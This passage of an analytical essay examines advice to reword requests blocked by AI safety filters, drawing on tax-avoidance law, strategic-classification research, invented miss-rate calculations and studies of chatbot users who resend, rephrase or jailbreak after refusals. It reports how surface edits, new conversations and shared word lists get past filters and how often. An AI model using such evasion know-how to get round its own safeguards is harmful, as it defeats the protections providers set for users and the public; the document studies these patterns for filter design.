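In a footnote, Dan-Cohen considers that even if officials never gave reasons, people might guess the decision rules from the pattern of outcomes. The DALL-E users who worked out which words to avoid had done this. Advice to reword makes such guessing a little easier, since users learn from it that the outcome can depend on the wording.

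The comparison with duress also suggests a limit to secrecy. Judges who accept the defence are more lenient than the public rule implies, and, as Dan-Cohen points out, a defendant is unlikely to complain about escaping an expected punishment. In a false positive, the filter is stricter than the published policy, so a user who obeyed the policy has good reason to complain, and without an explanation she cannot tell what went wrong. A provider that keeps its boundary secret to frustrate attackers still owes her some guidance on what to do next.

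It is hard to decide how much to tell a user whose request has been blocked. British accounting regulators faced a similar problem when they tried to stop devices like the orphan subsidiary by requiring companies to report the substance of their transactions. According to McBarnet, the new accounting standard took nine years and four drafts, partly because critics found the principle too vague. The regulators added detailed examples in response to demands for guidance, and some readers treated the examples as new rules they might be able to work around.

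An Australian review of business taxation aimed to clarify a general anti-avoidance rule without "mapping the minefield" for avoiders. McBarnet replies that this merely restates the problem. Any description clear enough to show honest taxpayers what is allowed will show avoiders too. She also sees some value in uncertainty, because people who are unsure how far a regulator's powers extend may be more cautious. That caution affects honest people too, and a filter that seems unpredictable could discourage a nurse from asking a legitimate question.

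Questions from the public can also be useful to officials. British tax advisers often asked the tax authority about "hypothetical" transactions or ones with the client's name removed. Officials were reluctant to give rulings on that basis, but they learned from the questions what avoiders were planning. A provider might learn something similar from a series of blocked and edited requests, if it links the attempts.

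### Guidance that simplifies

Most public bodies publish a simpler version of their test instead of the full one. Osofsky (2016), in *Smart Takes*, imagines a pizza shop owner who has paid $6,000 to repair the plumbing after a flood. The owner usually spends about $3,000 a year on plumbing and has heard that a business cannot deduct the cost of "improvements". The American tax regulations on this are almost unreadable, but the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, says in a guide that improvements "are generally major expenditures" and lists new plumbing as an example.

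The owner would probably conclude that the cost is not deductible, because it was twice the usual amount. But the regulations contain no test of whether an expenditure is "major", and some of their examples suggest that the owner could deduct this one. The guide is easy to follow and may lead the owner to pay too much tax.

In *Simplexity*, Blank and Osofsky (2017) use the title word for clear and simple explanations of the law that neither reduce its complexity nor draw attention to that complexity. Some of their IRS examples present disputed law as settled, some add the agency's own interpretation, and others leave out exceptions or other parts of the law. These simplifications can favour either the government or the taxpayer, and they spread through tax software and training materials for professionals.

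The burden is uneven because, Osofsky argues, sophisticated taxpayers can reject a simplification that would cost them money, while other people are more likely to follow it. Blank and Osofsky (2025) extended the research in *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance*, studying automated tools across the federal government from 2019 to 2023. They consider simplexity an inherent feature of such tools, because agencies must explain complicated law in simple terms.

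The advice to "try rephrasing your request" also simplifies, and its burden is just as uneven. What it leaves out doesn't hinder a skilled attacker, but a biology teacher may spend an hour rewording a request, or cut details that the answer needed, when the useful advice was to switch models.

Blank and Osofsky's main suggestion is that the IRS should mark the places where its guides simplify the law. OpenAI does this in a small way by warning that rewording does not guarantee a response. Marking simplifications matters more for filters than for taxes because a blocked user has nothing to look up, whereas an accountant can check the regulations behind an IRS guide.

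### Advisers and unclear rules

Many taxpayers never read the official guide, because they pay someone else to prepare their return. Klepper and Nagin (1989), in *The role of tax preparers in tax compliance*, found that preparers helped to enforce the law where it was clear but helped clients take advantage of any ambiguity. The data came from the IRS's compliance measurement programme for 1982.

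The finding is plausible but not settled. *Seeking professional Advice*, a 2019 conference paper, describes the research on preparers as mixed. About 60% of American filers choose to use a paid preparer. People with complicated or doubtful claims may be more likely to hire one, which makes it hard to tell how much of the difference the preparer caused.

Forum moderators and support staff play a similar role for blocked users. Anthropic's clear rule on reasoning extraction comes with advice that follows the rule, while the vague Veo message drew a reply about how to "bypass the filter". These two cases fit the pattern but don't prove it. A professional preparer may also face a penalty for bad advice, whereas a stranger on a forum risks very little.

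McBarnet's examples appear to contradict Klepper and Nagin, since the orphan subsidiary exploited the clarity of a rule. This may be partly because Klepper and Nagin measured non-compliance, and an arrangement that satisfied a clear rule to the letter would not necessarily count as non-compliance in their data. Ordinary preparers may also behave differently from the lawyers who advise large companies.

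An AI provider can explain clearly which requests its policy permits without disclosing exactly what its filter blocks. Parliament had no such option in 1985, because the definition of a subsidiary was both the published law and the test that officials applied, so clarifying the law also revealed the test. Good examples of permitted work would help advisers direct people towards it, although in biology even the examples may have to stay general.

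### How far the tax comparison goes

The comparison works best for a forbidden request that gets through after a superficial edit. The filter is meant to prevent a certain kind of answer, as the definition of a subsidiary was meant to prevent hidden losses. The user changes the wording and still gets the answer, much as company A changed the shares and votes and still controlled B.

The orphan subsidiary's designers could argue that it satisfied the law, but the edited request satisfies only the filter, because the usage policy forbids it in any wording. Under that policy, the user looks less like a tax avoider than like someone who has broken the law without being caught. The user's strongest excuse is that the provider's own message suggested trying again. It is a weak excuse, but a message that omits the policy does give it to the user.

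The comparison fails when the block is a false positive. The user's request was within the policy all along, so rewording it does not defeat the policy's purpose. She is like the pizza-shop owner who learns that the repair was deductible and claims it. Calling her edit circumvention would be as wrong as calling the owner's claim avoidance.

Narrowing a request resembles a legitimate step in company law. If A had really given up control of B, by selling its shares in B or accepting equal votes on the board, it could have left B out of its accounts without hiding anything it controlled. The administrator who asks only whether her server is vulnerable has likewise changed the substance of her request. Because the wording changes too, a reviewer has to look at what she would receive to tell whether the substance has changed.

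An orphan subsidiary required a cooperative bank, two classes of shares and expensive legal advice, which largely limited creative compliance to those with money or expertise, whereas anyone can reword an AI request. Tax officials can also often reopen a return and collect what a taxpayer owes. An AI provider can suspend an account but cannot take back a dangerous answer, so it has more reason than a tax authority to block too much at the outset. The people it wrongly blocks then have more reason to reword their requests.

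### Picciotto's objection

All of this assumes that a rule has a purpose that people more or less agree on, so that they know when they are defeating it. Picciotto (2005), in *Constructing Compliance*, doubts that this is usually so. People can sincerely disagree about what a rule requires, and someone who believes she is complying may look like an avoider to an official. In an informal exercise, he asked colleagues what expenses an employee could deduct from taxable income, and their answers varied significantly, even within a group of tax researchers.

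His main example is the Vestey family, British grocers who imported beef from Argentina. Britain taxed resident companies on their worldwide profits, and the courts treated a company as resident where its directors made the main decisions. The Vesteys' American rival, the Chicago Beef Trust, paid almost no tax on its large sales in Britain. In 1915 the family moved its headquarters to Argentina. William Vestey later told a royal commission that he wanted to come home and that his object was only "equality of taxation with the foreigner". When the government gave no assurance of equal treatment, he and his brother set up a trust in Paris to receive rent from their properties. They then won most of a long series of court cases against the tax authority.

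Picciotto accepts that the Vesteys avoided tax, but argues that they considered the government's claim illegitimate and that the government had no convincing principle for taxing income earned abroad by a foreign entity. Decades of such disputes, along with new legislation and treaties, gradually settled which country could tax what. He therefore thinks "game-playing" may be the wrong name for these contests, because players of a game agree on its rules. In a later version of the paper, Picciotto (2007) writes more generally that the meaning of rules is "not fixed ex ante" (in advance) but may emerge and change through these exchanges.

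The Vesteys stood to gain a great deal from their own reading of the law, so their sincerity is hard to judge. But the objection needs only some of these disagreements to be genuine, and with AI some surely are. Under Kaplow's distinction, lawmakers decide the content of a rule when they write it. Anthropic consulted experts when it revised its biology filter, so its view of which questions to allow presumably developed partly in response to them. For dual-use requests, a provider may not have a settled answer until someone presents a case it had not considered.

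This kind of exchange requires reasons. A researcher who explains her work in an appeal gives the provider grounds to change its mind, but a surface edit does not, and if it succeeds the provider may never learn that there was a disagreement. McBarnet observes that avoiders treat a regulator's failure to challenge a practice as approval and build on it, and a user could just as easily mistake an unblocked answer for proof that the policy allows the request. Picciotto's account fits the toxicologist who disputes that her work is dangerous much better than it fits someone who knows that the request is forbidden and is only looking for words that the filter will miss.

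## When rewording weakens a filter, worked through with numbers

Someone looking only for words the filter will miss still has to decide whether finding them is worth the effort. Computer scientists call the study of such decisions strategic classification, in which people change their inputs to an automated classifier to get a better result. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits students partly by the number of books in their parents' home. That number is correlated with success at school, but parents who know it counts can buy an attic full of books and leave them unread.

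### When an edit is worth making

The model is a game between two players. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant, who knows how it works, may then change his input at a cost. For a user facing a safety filter, Contestant's choice is

Δ(*x*) = the *y* that maximises *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*).

Here *x* is the user's original request, and *y* is any version he could send, including *x* itself. The filter's decision *f*(*y*) is +1 if it allows that version and −1 if it blocks it. The function *c*(*x*, *y*) measures what he loses by changing *x* into *y*, on the same scale, and Δ(*x*) is the version he ends up sending. Going from blocked to allowed gains him 2, so he edits a blocked request only if he would lose less than 2 by changing it into a version that passes. If the original would pass, he sends it unchanged.

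By Jury's standard, a decision is correct if it matches the right answer for the original input. If the usage policy determines that answer, passing an edited request is a success when the policy permits the original request and an error when the policy forbids it, even if two users made the same edit.

An edit takes effort, and it can also remove something the user wanted. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, where a spammer could remove a link to malicious software, but the message would then lose its purpose. Similarly, someone who wants a forbidden answer gives up the part he wanted if he narrows his request. An administrator who only needed to know whether her server was vulnerable loses little by narrowing hers. A surface edit takes either of them a few seconds.

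Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025) apply a similar model to social media in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, where users change a post just enough to pass the filter. The paper treats the change as beneficial if the original post would have been blocked, because its setting has no independent record of which posts are harmful. An AI provider has a usage policy to check against, so it can't assume that every edit that passes the filter is an improvement.

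### Improvement and gaming

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, distinguish effort that improves what an evaluator cares about from effort that only improves the measurement. In their main example, a teacher grades a test and homework. A student can study, which raises both marks, or cheat on the test and copy the homework.

Suppose an hour of studying adds two points to both the test mark and the homework mark, while an hour of cheating adds three points to the test and an hour of copying adds three to the homework. Matching an hour of study would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 of copying, or 80 minutes in total. The teacher can therefore weight the test and homework so that studying is the student's best choice, even though it is the slower way to raise either mark alone. If cheating and copying earned five points an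 hour, the same marks would take only 48 minutes, and no grading scheme that rewards higher marks could make it best for the student to spend all her time studying.

Clarifying a request resembles studying because it gives the provider a better basis for its decision, while a surface edit resembles copying homework because it changes only the filter's measurement. The analogy is imperfect because studying changes what the student knows, whereas clarification changes what the provider knows about the task, not the task itself. A surface edit can also correct a false positive, where the filter's original measurement was wrong.

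Even honest users will tend to choose the easiest revision. A biologist has little reason to write a paragraph about her research if replacing one word works as often. She has more reason if the explanation also gets her a better answer from the main model.

Repeated tests can change people's incentive to game them. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models people who face a series of increasingly difficult tests. Genuine improvement partly carries over to the next test, while gaming takes new effort each time, so improvement can be the better long-term choice even when gaming takes less effort. This model fits rewording badly, because a wording that gets past a filter today may work again tomorrow with no further effort.

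### Filters whose criteria are hidden

Contestant knows the classifier, but users of AI models don't know exactly what the filter blocks. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy is a lasting defence, since outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when people learn the classifier imperfectly. It defines the "price of opacity" as the classifier's error rate when people respond to their estimate of it, minus its error rate when they respond to the actual classifier.

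Keeping the rule secret can make a classifier much less accurate, even when applicants estimate the rule well. People change their applications just enough to cross the boundary where they think it lies, so many end up close to it, and a small error in their estimate can put them all on the wrong side. Some are qualified applicants who would have succeeded if they had known the rule. In experiments with loan data, secrecy did the most harm to people with few social connections, who had fewer other people's results to learn from. In other cases, secrecy can make the classifier more accurate.

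In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) also find that keeping a classifier secret can lead to more mistakes. In their model, when the current classifier is hidden, people respond to an average of past ones, and in the worst case the decision-maker makes many times more mistakes than if it had revealed the current one.

A field experiment in Kenya points the other way. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, recruited 1,557 people and offered them money if an app judged from their phone use that they had, for example, a high income. Some participants could see the app's decision rule, while others knew only the goal. Revealing the rule raised the average prediction error of a standard model by 23%. People who knew only the goal often seemed to change their behaviour in the wrong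 direction, making fewer calls when the rule rewarded more, although these estimates are noisy.

Advice that only says to rephrase leaves users in a similar position, because it gives them a goal without the filter's criteria. But the Kenyan participants waited until the end of the week to be paid, while a blocked user can see the result of each edit within seconds. So although secrecy worked fairly well in Kenya, the theoretical papers are a useful warning about filters that people can test repeatedly.

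### One revision in an invented example

Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are forbidden. Its filter blocks 95% of the forbidden requests and 1% of the permitted ones. The provider then advises every blocked user to revise the request once. After revision, 60% of the blocked permitted requests and 10% of the blocked forbidden ones pass. These figures are invented.

| | Permitted | Forbidden |
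|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 999,000 | 1,000 |
| Blocked at first | 9,990 | 950 |
| Allowed after one revision | 5,994 | 95 |
| Still blocked | 3,996 | 855 |

The advice restores 5,994 legitimate answers. It also lets through 95 more forbidden requests, in addition to the 50 that passed on the first attempt, for a total of 145. The false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.4%, while the miss rate rises from 5% to 14.5%.

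Doctors do similar arithmetic when they retest only the patients whose first result was positive. According to *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on tropical diseases, the share of true cases detected by both tests is the share detected by the first multiplied by the share detected by the second. Here that is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. In medicine, however, the second test is usually a different and more specific one, whereas a blocked user submits a reworded request to the same filter.

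The advice restores about 63 answers for each miss (5,994 divided by 95), so it is worthwhile only if one miss does less harm than 63 restored answers do good. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes the same kind of exchange rate in medicine. A man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, but not below that, treats a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. In the invented example, about 1.6% of the requests that pass after revision are forbidden, and a provider that follows the advice to its break-even point accepts that risk.

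Compared with no filter at all, the filter with advice stops 855 forbidden requests but leaves 3,996 permitted ones blocked, so it is worth having if a miss does more harm than about 4.7 wrongly blocked requests. The advice therefore makes sense when a miss does as much harm as about 5 to 63 wrongly blocked requests. A filter for mildly offensive pictures might fall in that range. A filter meant to prevent help with biological weapons would probably fall above it, even though most misses would lead to no attack.

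### Further tries

If users may revise their requests three times, and each try has the same chance of success regardless of earlier results, total misses rise to about 307.

| Revisions | Legitimate answers restored | Total misses | Answers restored per new miss in that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | – |
| 1 | 5,994 | 145 | 63 |
| 2 | 8,392 | 231 | 28 |
| 3 | 9,351 | 307 | 12 |

Each round of rewording has a worse tradeoff than the one before. Most permitted requests pass early, so later rounds unblock few of them, while most forbidden requests are still blocked and could get through on another try. A provider that considers letting one forbidden request through as bad as answering 40 permitted ones is good should want users to reword once and then stop.

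Real tries are not independent, because the reworded request usually resembles the original and goes to the same filter. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* makes the same point about medical tests, which may repeat a mistake when they are rerun under the same conditions.

Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, show how much assuming independence can mislead, using records of patients who took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test detected nine of ten cancers. If the tests had been independent, the chance of detecting a cancer at least once would have been 99.0%. But the second test missed the same patient as the first, so the observed figure was still 90.0%. Ten cancers are very few, but the 1,299 patients without cancer showed the same tendency. If the tests had been independent, 81.1% of these patients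 would have been expected to test negative both times, but 86.4% did.

Unchanged context is one source of correlation. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) found that among ChatGPT users who re-sent refused story prompts in both a new conversation and the old one, the success rates were 28% in the new conversation and 7% in the old one. Requests and users also differ. In the Kenyan experiment, people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times easier to change their measured behaviour than people at the 10th.

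Such differences slow the growth in misses. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains a similar effect in AI models that attempt the same set of problems many times. The chance of failing every attempt at a given problem shrinks exponentially, but the average over all problems shrinks much more slowly because a few very hard ones remain unsolved.

The same average pass rate of 10% can therefore produce very different totals. If half of the 950 blocked forbidden requests have a 20% chance of passing on each try and the other half have no chance, three tries lead to about 282 misses instead of 307. If one in ten always passes when revised and the rest never do, the total stays at 145 however many times people try.

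Correlation can also worsen the tradeoff of allowing further tries. Suppose the 3,996 permitted requests that fail the first revision lie inside a deliberate safety margin and will never pass, while forbidden requests keep their independent 10% chance of passing. The second and third tries then restore no legitimate answers and add about 162 misses. Attackers may do even better if they learn something about the filter from each block.

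### Changing the pass rates

The break-even point for one revision is

(blocked permitted requests × their pass rate) ÷ (blocked forbidden requests × their pass rate).

The filter blocks about 10.5 permitted requests for every forbidden one, so the break-even point is 10.5 times the ratio of the two pass rates.

| Permitted requests that pass | Forbidden requests that pass | Answers restored | Total misses | Break-even point |
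|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 5,994 | 69 | 315 |
| 60% | 10% | 5,994 | 145 | 63 |
| 60% | 30% | 5,994 | 335 | 21 |
| 20% | 10% | 1,998 | 145 | 21 |
| 60% | 60% | 5,994 | 620 | 10.5 |
| 10% | 10% | 999 | 145 | 10.5 |

A high success rate among legitimate users does not show that the advice is good. If rewording works for 60% of legitimate users and 60% of harmful ones, the advice restores as many answers as in the original example but causes six times as many new misses. When the two rates are equal, the provider could get the same result by unblocking that share of requests at random, without making users reword them.

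The provider could also raise the filter's threshold, which requires no effort from users. Advising users to reword is better only if it separates permitted from forbidden requests more accurately than raising the threshold would.

This favours advice that is easy for honest users to follow and hard for others. Narrowing a request works well when the user really drops the forbidden part. Adding true context helps if people with forbidden requests find it hard to invent a convincing story, though many may not. There is less reason to expect surface edits to favour permitted requests, since they hardly helped harmless queries in Xue and colleagues' experiment.

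The break-even point also depends on how rare forbidden requests are. If only 100 of the million were forbidden and the original rates stayed the same, the break-even point would rise to about 630. A provider could therefore reasonably advise rewording in a general chatbot but not in a product that attracts many attackers.

### Attackers, habits and the cost of staying blocked

The example counts every change that follows the advice as an effect of it, but determined attackers reword their requests without being told to. If half of the 95 new misses would have happened anyway, the break-even point doubles to about 126. Many legitimate users would also have tried again without the advice, and if they account for half of the restored answers, the break-even point returns to 63. To measure the effect, a provider would have to compare users who saw the advice with similar users who did not. The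 extra misses might come mostly from casual users who would otherwise have given up, and who may be less dangerous than the attackers who persist.

The model also treats each request separately, but a user who finds a wording that works can start with it next time or post it on a forum, as the DALL-E users did with their lists of words to avoid. If shared wordings raise the number of forbidden requests that pass at the first attempt from 50 to 100, another 90 then pass after revision. That makes 190 misses in total and lowers the break-even point to about 43. Legitimate users share wordings too, which would offset some of the loss.

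Retraining may not quickly produce a stable filter. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues chose to show how retraining can fail, a rule retrained only on the latest round of behaviour kept switching between two poor versions. Training on all past rounds eventually worked, but needed more than a thousand rounds to approach a stable rule.

The example also gives every restored answer the same value, whether it goes to a nurse checking a treatment or to someone settling a bet, and it leaves out the time people spend on revisions. If the time a legitimate user spends on each revision is worth a tenth as much as an answer, the 9,990 revisions cancel out the benefit of 999 answers, and the break-even point falls to about 53. But if a block discourages people from asking about a subject again, they lose more than a single answer, and advice that gets them past the block is worth more than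 the example assumes.

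## What chatbot users do after a refusal

In the invented example, every blocked user revised the request once. Real users may also give up, resend the same text or start a new conversation, and public chatbot logs give some idea of how often they do. Researchers identify refusals in these logs from the model's replies, so most of the evidence is about models declining requests rather than separate safety filters blocking them.

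Refusals are rare in ordinary chatbot use. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that refusals made up about 2.5% of sampled responses in one public chat log, LMSYS-Chat-1M, and fewer than 1% in another, WildChat. The studies below therefore focus on riskier prompts, whose senders may not be typical users.

### Resending the same prompt

WildChat holds about 4.8 million ChatGPT conversations from people who let researchers publish what they wrote in return for free access to OpenAI's models. Deshmukh and colleagues used the log to study how people revise requests for stories. They kept English prompts of at least 20 words and had a language model pick out the story requests, which left 275,635 prompts. When they checked 100 prompts by hand, they found that the model had missed no story requests, but about a fifth of the prompts it picked were not story requests.

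Someone who wants another version of a story often opens a new conversation and pastes in an edited prompt. To link these versions, the researchers compared the opening 300 tokens (words or parts of words) of each prompt. They broke each opening into overlapping three-token sequences and measured the similarity of two prompts, *A* and *B*, as

*J*(*A*, *B*) = (sequences in both) ÷ (sequences in either).

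The researchers grouped prompts with a similarity of at least 0.5, then linked each prompt to the most similar earlier one in its group. This produced 24,291 "edit trees" that branch wherever a user returned to an older version. For 94.2% of the linked prompts, the earlier version was in a different conversation, so a study that looked at one conversation at a time would have missed nearly all of this editing.

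The models refused about 23% of explicit story prompts (those with sexual, fetish or body-humour content) and 1.9% of the others. Of the sensitive prompts that followed a refusal, 17% were the same text resent within two hours, compared with 8% of those that followed an answer. People also resend prompts that worked, presumably to get another story, so only the difference of nine percentage points suggests a reaction to the refusal.

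Resending a request unchanged is not rewording it. About 15% of all the edits the study labelled changed the wording but not the story. That figure covers edits across all the trees, not just those made after refusals, so it doesn't show how often refused users reword their requests.

For the average user, about 36% of resends after a refusal got past it. The lower rates of 28% in new conversations and 7% in old ones come only from users who tried both. These figures show how often a request succeeds unchanged, which is the baseline for judging rewording. If, hypothetically, 40% of reworded requests got an answer and 36% would have got one unchanged, the new wording would have added only four points. A user who changes one word and then gets an answer will naturally credit the word, and some of the forum advice about words to avoid may have begun this way.

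Resending the same request should work less well against a filter that reads only the request, because the same text will normally get the same score. An image generator can be less predictable. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), a study of queer artists using DALL-E 3, describes the system's moderation as stochastic, meaning the same prompt could pass once and fail the next time. The researchers also found that several words critical of the police were among those most associated with rejection, while a politer word for the police was associated with acceptance. Wording may therefore have mattered to this filter, but prompts that use different words often ask for different pictures, and the researchers warn against treating the analysis as a full audit.

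Deshmukh and colleagues also found that 83.1% of the trees containing a jailbreak prompt began with one. They conclude that users typically start with a jailbreak instead of turning to one after a refusal. That fits the idea that determined attackers don't need advice to reword. But the method may exaggerate the pattern, because putting a long jailbreak text in front of a refused request could change its opening enough that the new version starts a separate tree.

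A long series of edits is not good evidence of evasion either. When the same users wrote both explicit and other stories, the trees for their explicit stories were 1.78 times as large as those for their other stories. Among trees without any refusals, the explicit ones were still 1.54 times as large, which means that much of the extra editing came from interest in the material.

### Leaving the conversation

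Many people send nothing further after a refusal. It is hard to tell how often the refusal is the reason, because people who send risky prompts tend to have shorter conversations anyway. With one model, Koala-13b, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but adjusting for what they had asked reduced the gap to about 3 points.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, made that adjustment by treating the randomness of language models as a natural experiment. A model chooses its words partly by chance, so it may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. For example, ten conversations with a 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo contained the same word-for-word request for a synopsis of an invented episode based on the film *Encanto*, and the model refused nine times and answered once. If chance alone decided which conversations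 got the refusal, any difference in what the users did next would be an effect of the refusal.

The outcome *Y* is 1 if the user sends another message in the same conversation and 0 if not. *T* is 1 if the model's first reply is a refusal. Kireyev estimates

*τ* = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *T* = 1],

the average difference that refusal made in the conversations where it happened. *Y*(1) is what the user does if refused, and *Y*(0) is what the same user would have done if answered, which nobody observes. A statistical model has to predict it from similar conversations. Write *m*(*X*) for the predicted chance that a user who sent prompt *X* would continue after an answer, *e*(*X*) for the predicted chance that the model refuses *X*, and *n* for the number of refused conversations. The estimate is then

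(1/*n*) × [ Σ over refused (*Y* − *m*(*X*)) − Σ over answered *w*(*X*)(*Y* − *m*(*X*)) ], with *w*(*X*) = *e*(*X*) ÷ (1 − *e*(*X*)).

In one of the refused *Encanto* conversations, the predicted chance of continuing after an answer was 29%. The user left, so the first sum falls by 0.29. The second sum corrects for poor predictions, giving most weight to answered prompts that the model was likely to refuse. In the one conversation where the model answered, the predicted chance was 37%, but that user also left. Because that prediction was too high, the correction reduces the estimated effect of refusal.

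Kireyev applied the method to 15 models, some of them in more than one set of conversations, and used only prompts to which OpenAI's moderation tool had given at least a slight risk score. Of the 19 combinations of model and conversation set, 13 had enough data for a reasonably precise estimate. The LMSYS conversations come from a public site where people try out different models. The WildChat conversations are either general traffic or a sample chosen for its risky prompts.

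| Model and source | Effect of refusal on continuing (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (WildChat, risky) | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 (WildChat, risky) | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b (LMSYS) | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 (WildChat, risky) | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, general) | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
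| Vicuna-13b (LMSYS) | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, risky) | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini (WildChat, risky) | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b (LMSYS) | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini (WildChat, general) | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini (WildChat, risky) | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b, without chat training (LMSYS) | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (WildChat, risky) | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

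In the first seven rows, refusals made users less likely to continue, by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The intervals for the other six rows include zero. GPT-4o appears twice with different results, so the effect depends partly on who is using the model and what they ask for.

The method assumes that nothing outside the prompt's content and risk score influences both the refusal and the user's next step. Kireyev can test how large a hidden influence would have to be to change the result, but cannot rule one out. The refusal labels are also imperfect. When a different classifier labeled the refusals, the Vicuna-13b effect shrank to −1.8 and was no longer distinguishable from zero, while the three GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo effects remained clear.

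GPT-3.5 Turbo has the only sizeable positive estimate, and Kireyev traces it to persistent users. After a refusal, 41% of their next messages were blank, which worked as a retry. Of the rest, 78% repeated, rephrased or escalated the refused request. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the estimate fell to +1.9, again with an interval that included zero.

### What the persistent users sent

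Kireyev also had a language model classify the next message in all 3,046 conversations that continued after a refusal, and in 2,000 that continued after an answer. The table leaves out blank messages.

| Next message | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats, rephrases or refines the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Jailbreak or other escalation | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| New topic | 9.8% | 7.8% |
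| Complaint | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanks or small talk | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Other | 1.5% | 0.8% |

The 58.3% is probably the closest published figure to a rate of rewording after refusal. But the category combines unchanged retries with reworded ones, and it would count a clarification the same way as a surface edit. Repeating or refining the request was even more common among users who continued after an answer, so it is normal in longer chatbot conversations. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that undergraduates also often kept going when a conversation broke down, though these breakdowns were not specifically safety refusals.

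Jailbreaks were three times as common after a refusal as after an answer. This does not show that refusals provoke them, because the comparison does not match the two groups by prompt. People already trying to get forbidden material would be more likely to be refused.

The percentages also cover only users who continued the conversation after a refusal. The 13 combinations include about 22,200 refused conversations, of which roughly 14% continued. So only about 7% of all refused conversations contain a next message that repeated or rephrased the request, and about 2% contain an escalation.

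Those figures are low partly because Kireyev looked only within a single conversation. A user who pastes the same prompt into a new conversation counts as having left. In the story study, most edited prompts turned up in a new conversation, where resends also worked better. Kireyev's own data contain many such repeat attempts. In the three largest WildChat samples, 77% to 84% of the pairs of near-identical prompts came from the same internet address. Kireyev presents the result as a negative effect within the conversation, and it does not show what share of people gave up.

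### What users say about their motives

Logs rarely show why someone tried again after a refusal. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a survey that asked users for their reasons. The survey took place in June and July 2024 and covered 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least weekly. About 42% of those who answered the question had been refused. About 28% had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had refused, or roughly two-thirds of those who had been refused.

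Respondents chose the three motives offered almost equally often, with 129 wanting to explore the chatbot's limits, 121 to entertain themselves and 120 to get particular information. Some gave more than one reason. Grosse and Ebert call all of this jailbreaking, in a deliberately broad sense, although they wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would often be a better description. One respondent had been writing a book with a gory scene. Another said "I was doing nothing wrong" and that the chatbot had misunderstood the request.

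That last respondent was describing a false positive, or mistaken refusal. Someone who responded to one by adding true context would have answered yes to the same question as someone seeking forbidden instructions, so the 28% who said yes can't be used to estimate how many people had learned to get around the filters. The figure does show that trying again was common among ordinary users in 2024. The answers are self-reported and may omit attempts that respondents had forgotten or preferred not to mention.

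### How the style of a refusal affects people

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared different ways for a chatbot to refuse a request. In the experiment, 480 Americans each rated eight exchanges with a chatbot. The researchers assigned a motive for each request. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes might be a humorist compiling a light-hearted book or someone looking for jokes to use against a group of people.

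The participant then saw one of five prepared replies: a bare refusal, a refusal with reasons, a refusal that offered related information, a vague answer without usable detail, or a full answer. People liked the full answer best, whether their assigned motive was harmless or malicious. The vague answer, which the researchers call partial compliance, came second and reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a bare refusal. Refusals that gave reasons or related information also reduced negative reactions, but by less.

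Partial compliance could have a drawback for people with permitted requests. Because the reply does not state a refusal, a nurse might assume a vague answer is the best the model can do and never learn that she could add context or apply for access. The experiment measured opinions of a single reply, so it could not detect this or show whether people with malicious motives would have stopped there or asked again. Participants also may not have kept to their assigned roles.

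Other experiments also found that people dislike unexplained refusals. *As an AI Language Model I Cannot* (2024) compared brief denials with factual, diverting and opinionated ones. People's perceptions of them differed significantly, and the brief ones were especially frustrating. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate a series of 18 prepared replies to test how much explanations help when refusals accumulate. Explanations made refusals more satisfying when they were occasional, but not when they were frequent.

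These refusals were about missing or conflicting information, not safety, and participants couldn't reformulate their questions. If the result also holds for safety refusals, an explanation might satisfy a programmer who is blocked once a month but do little for a biology teacher who is blocked in every session. Participants also preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones, so satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a refusal message works.

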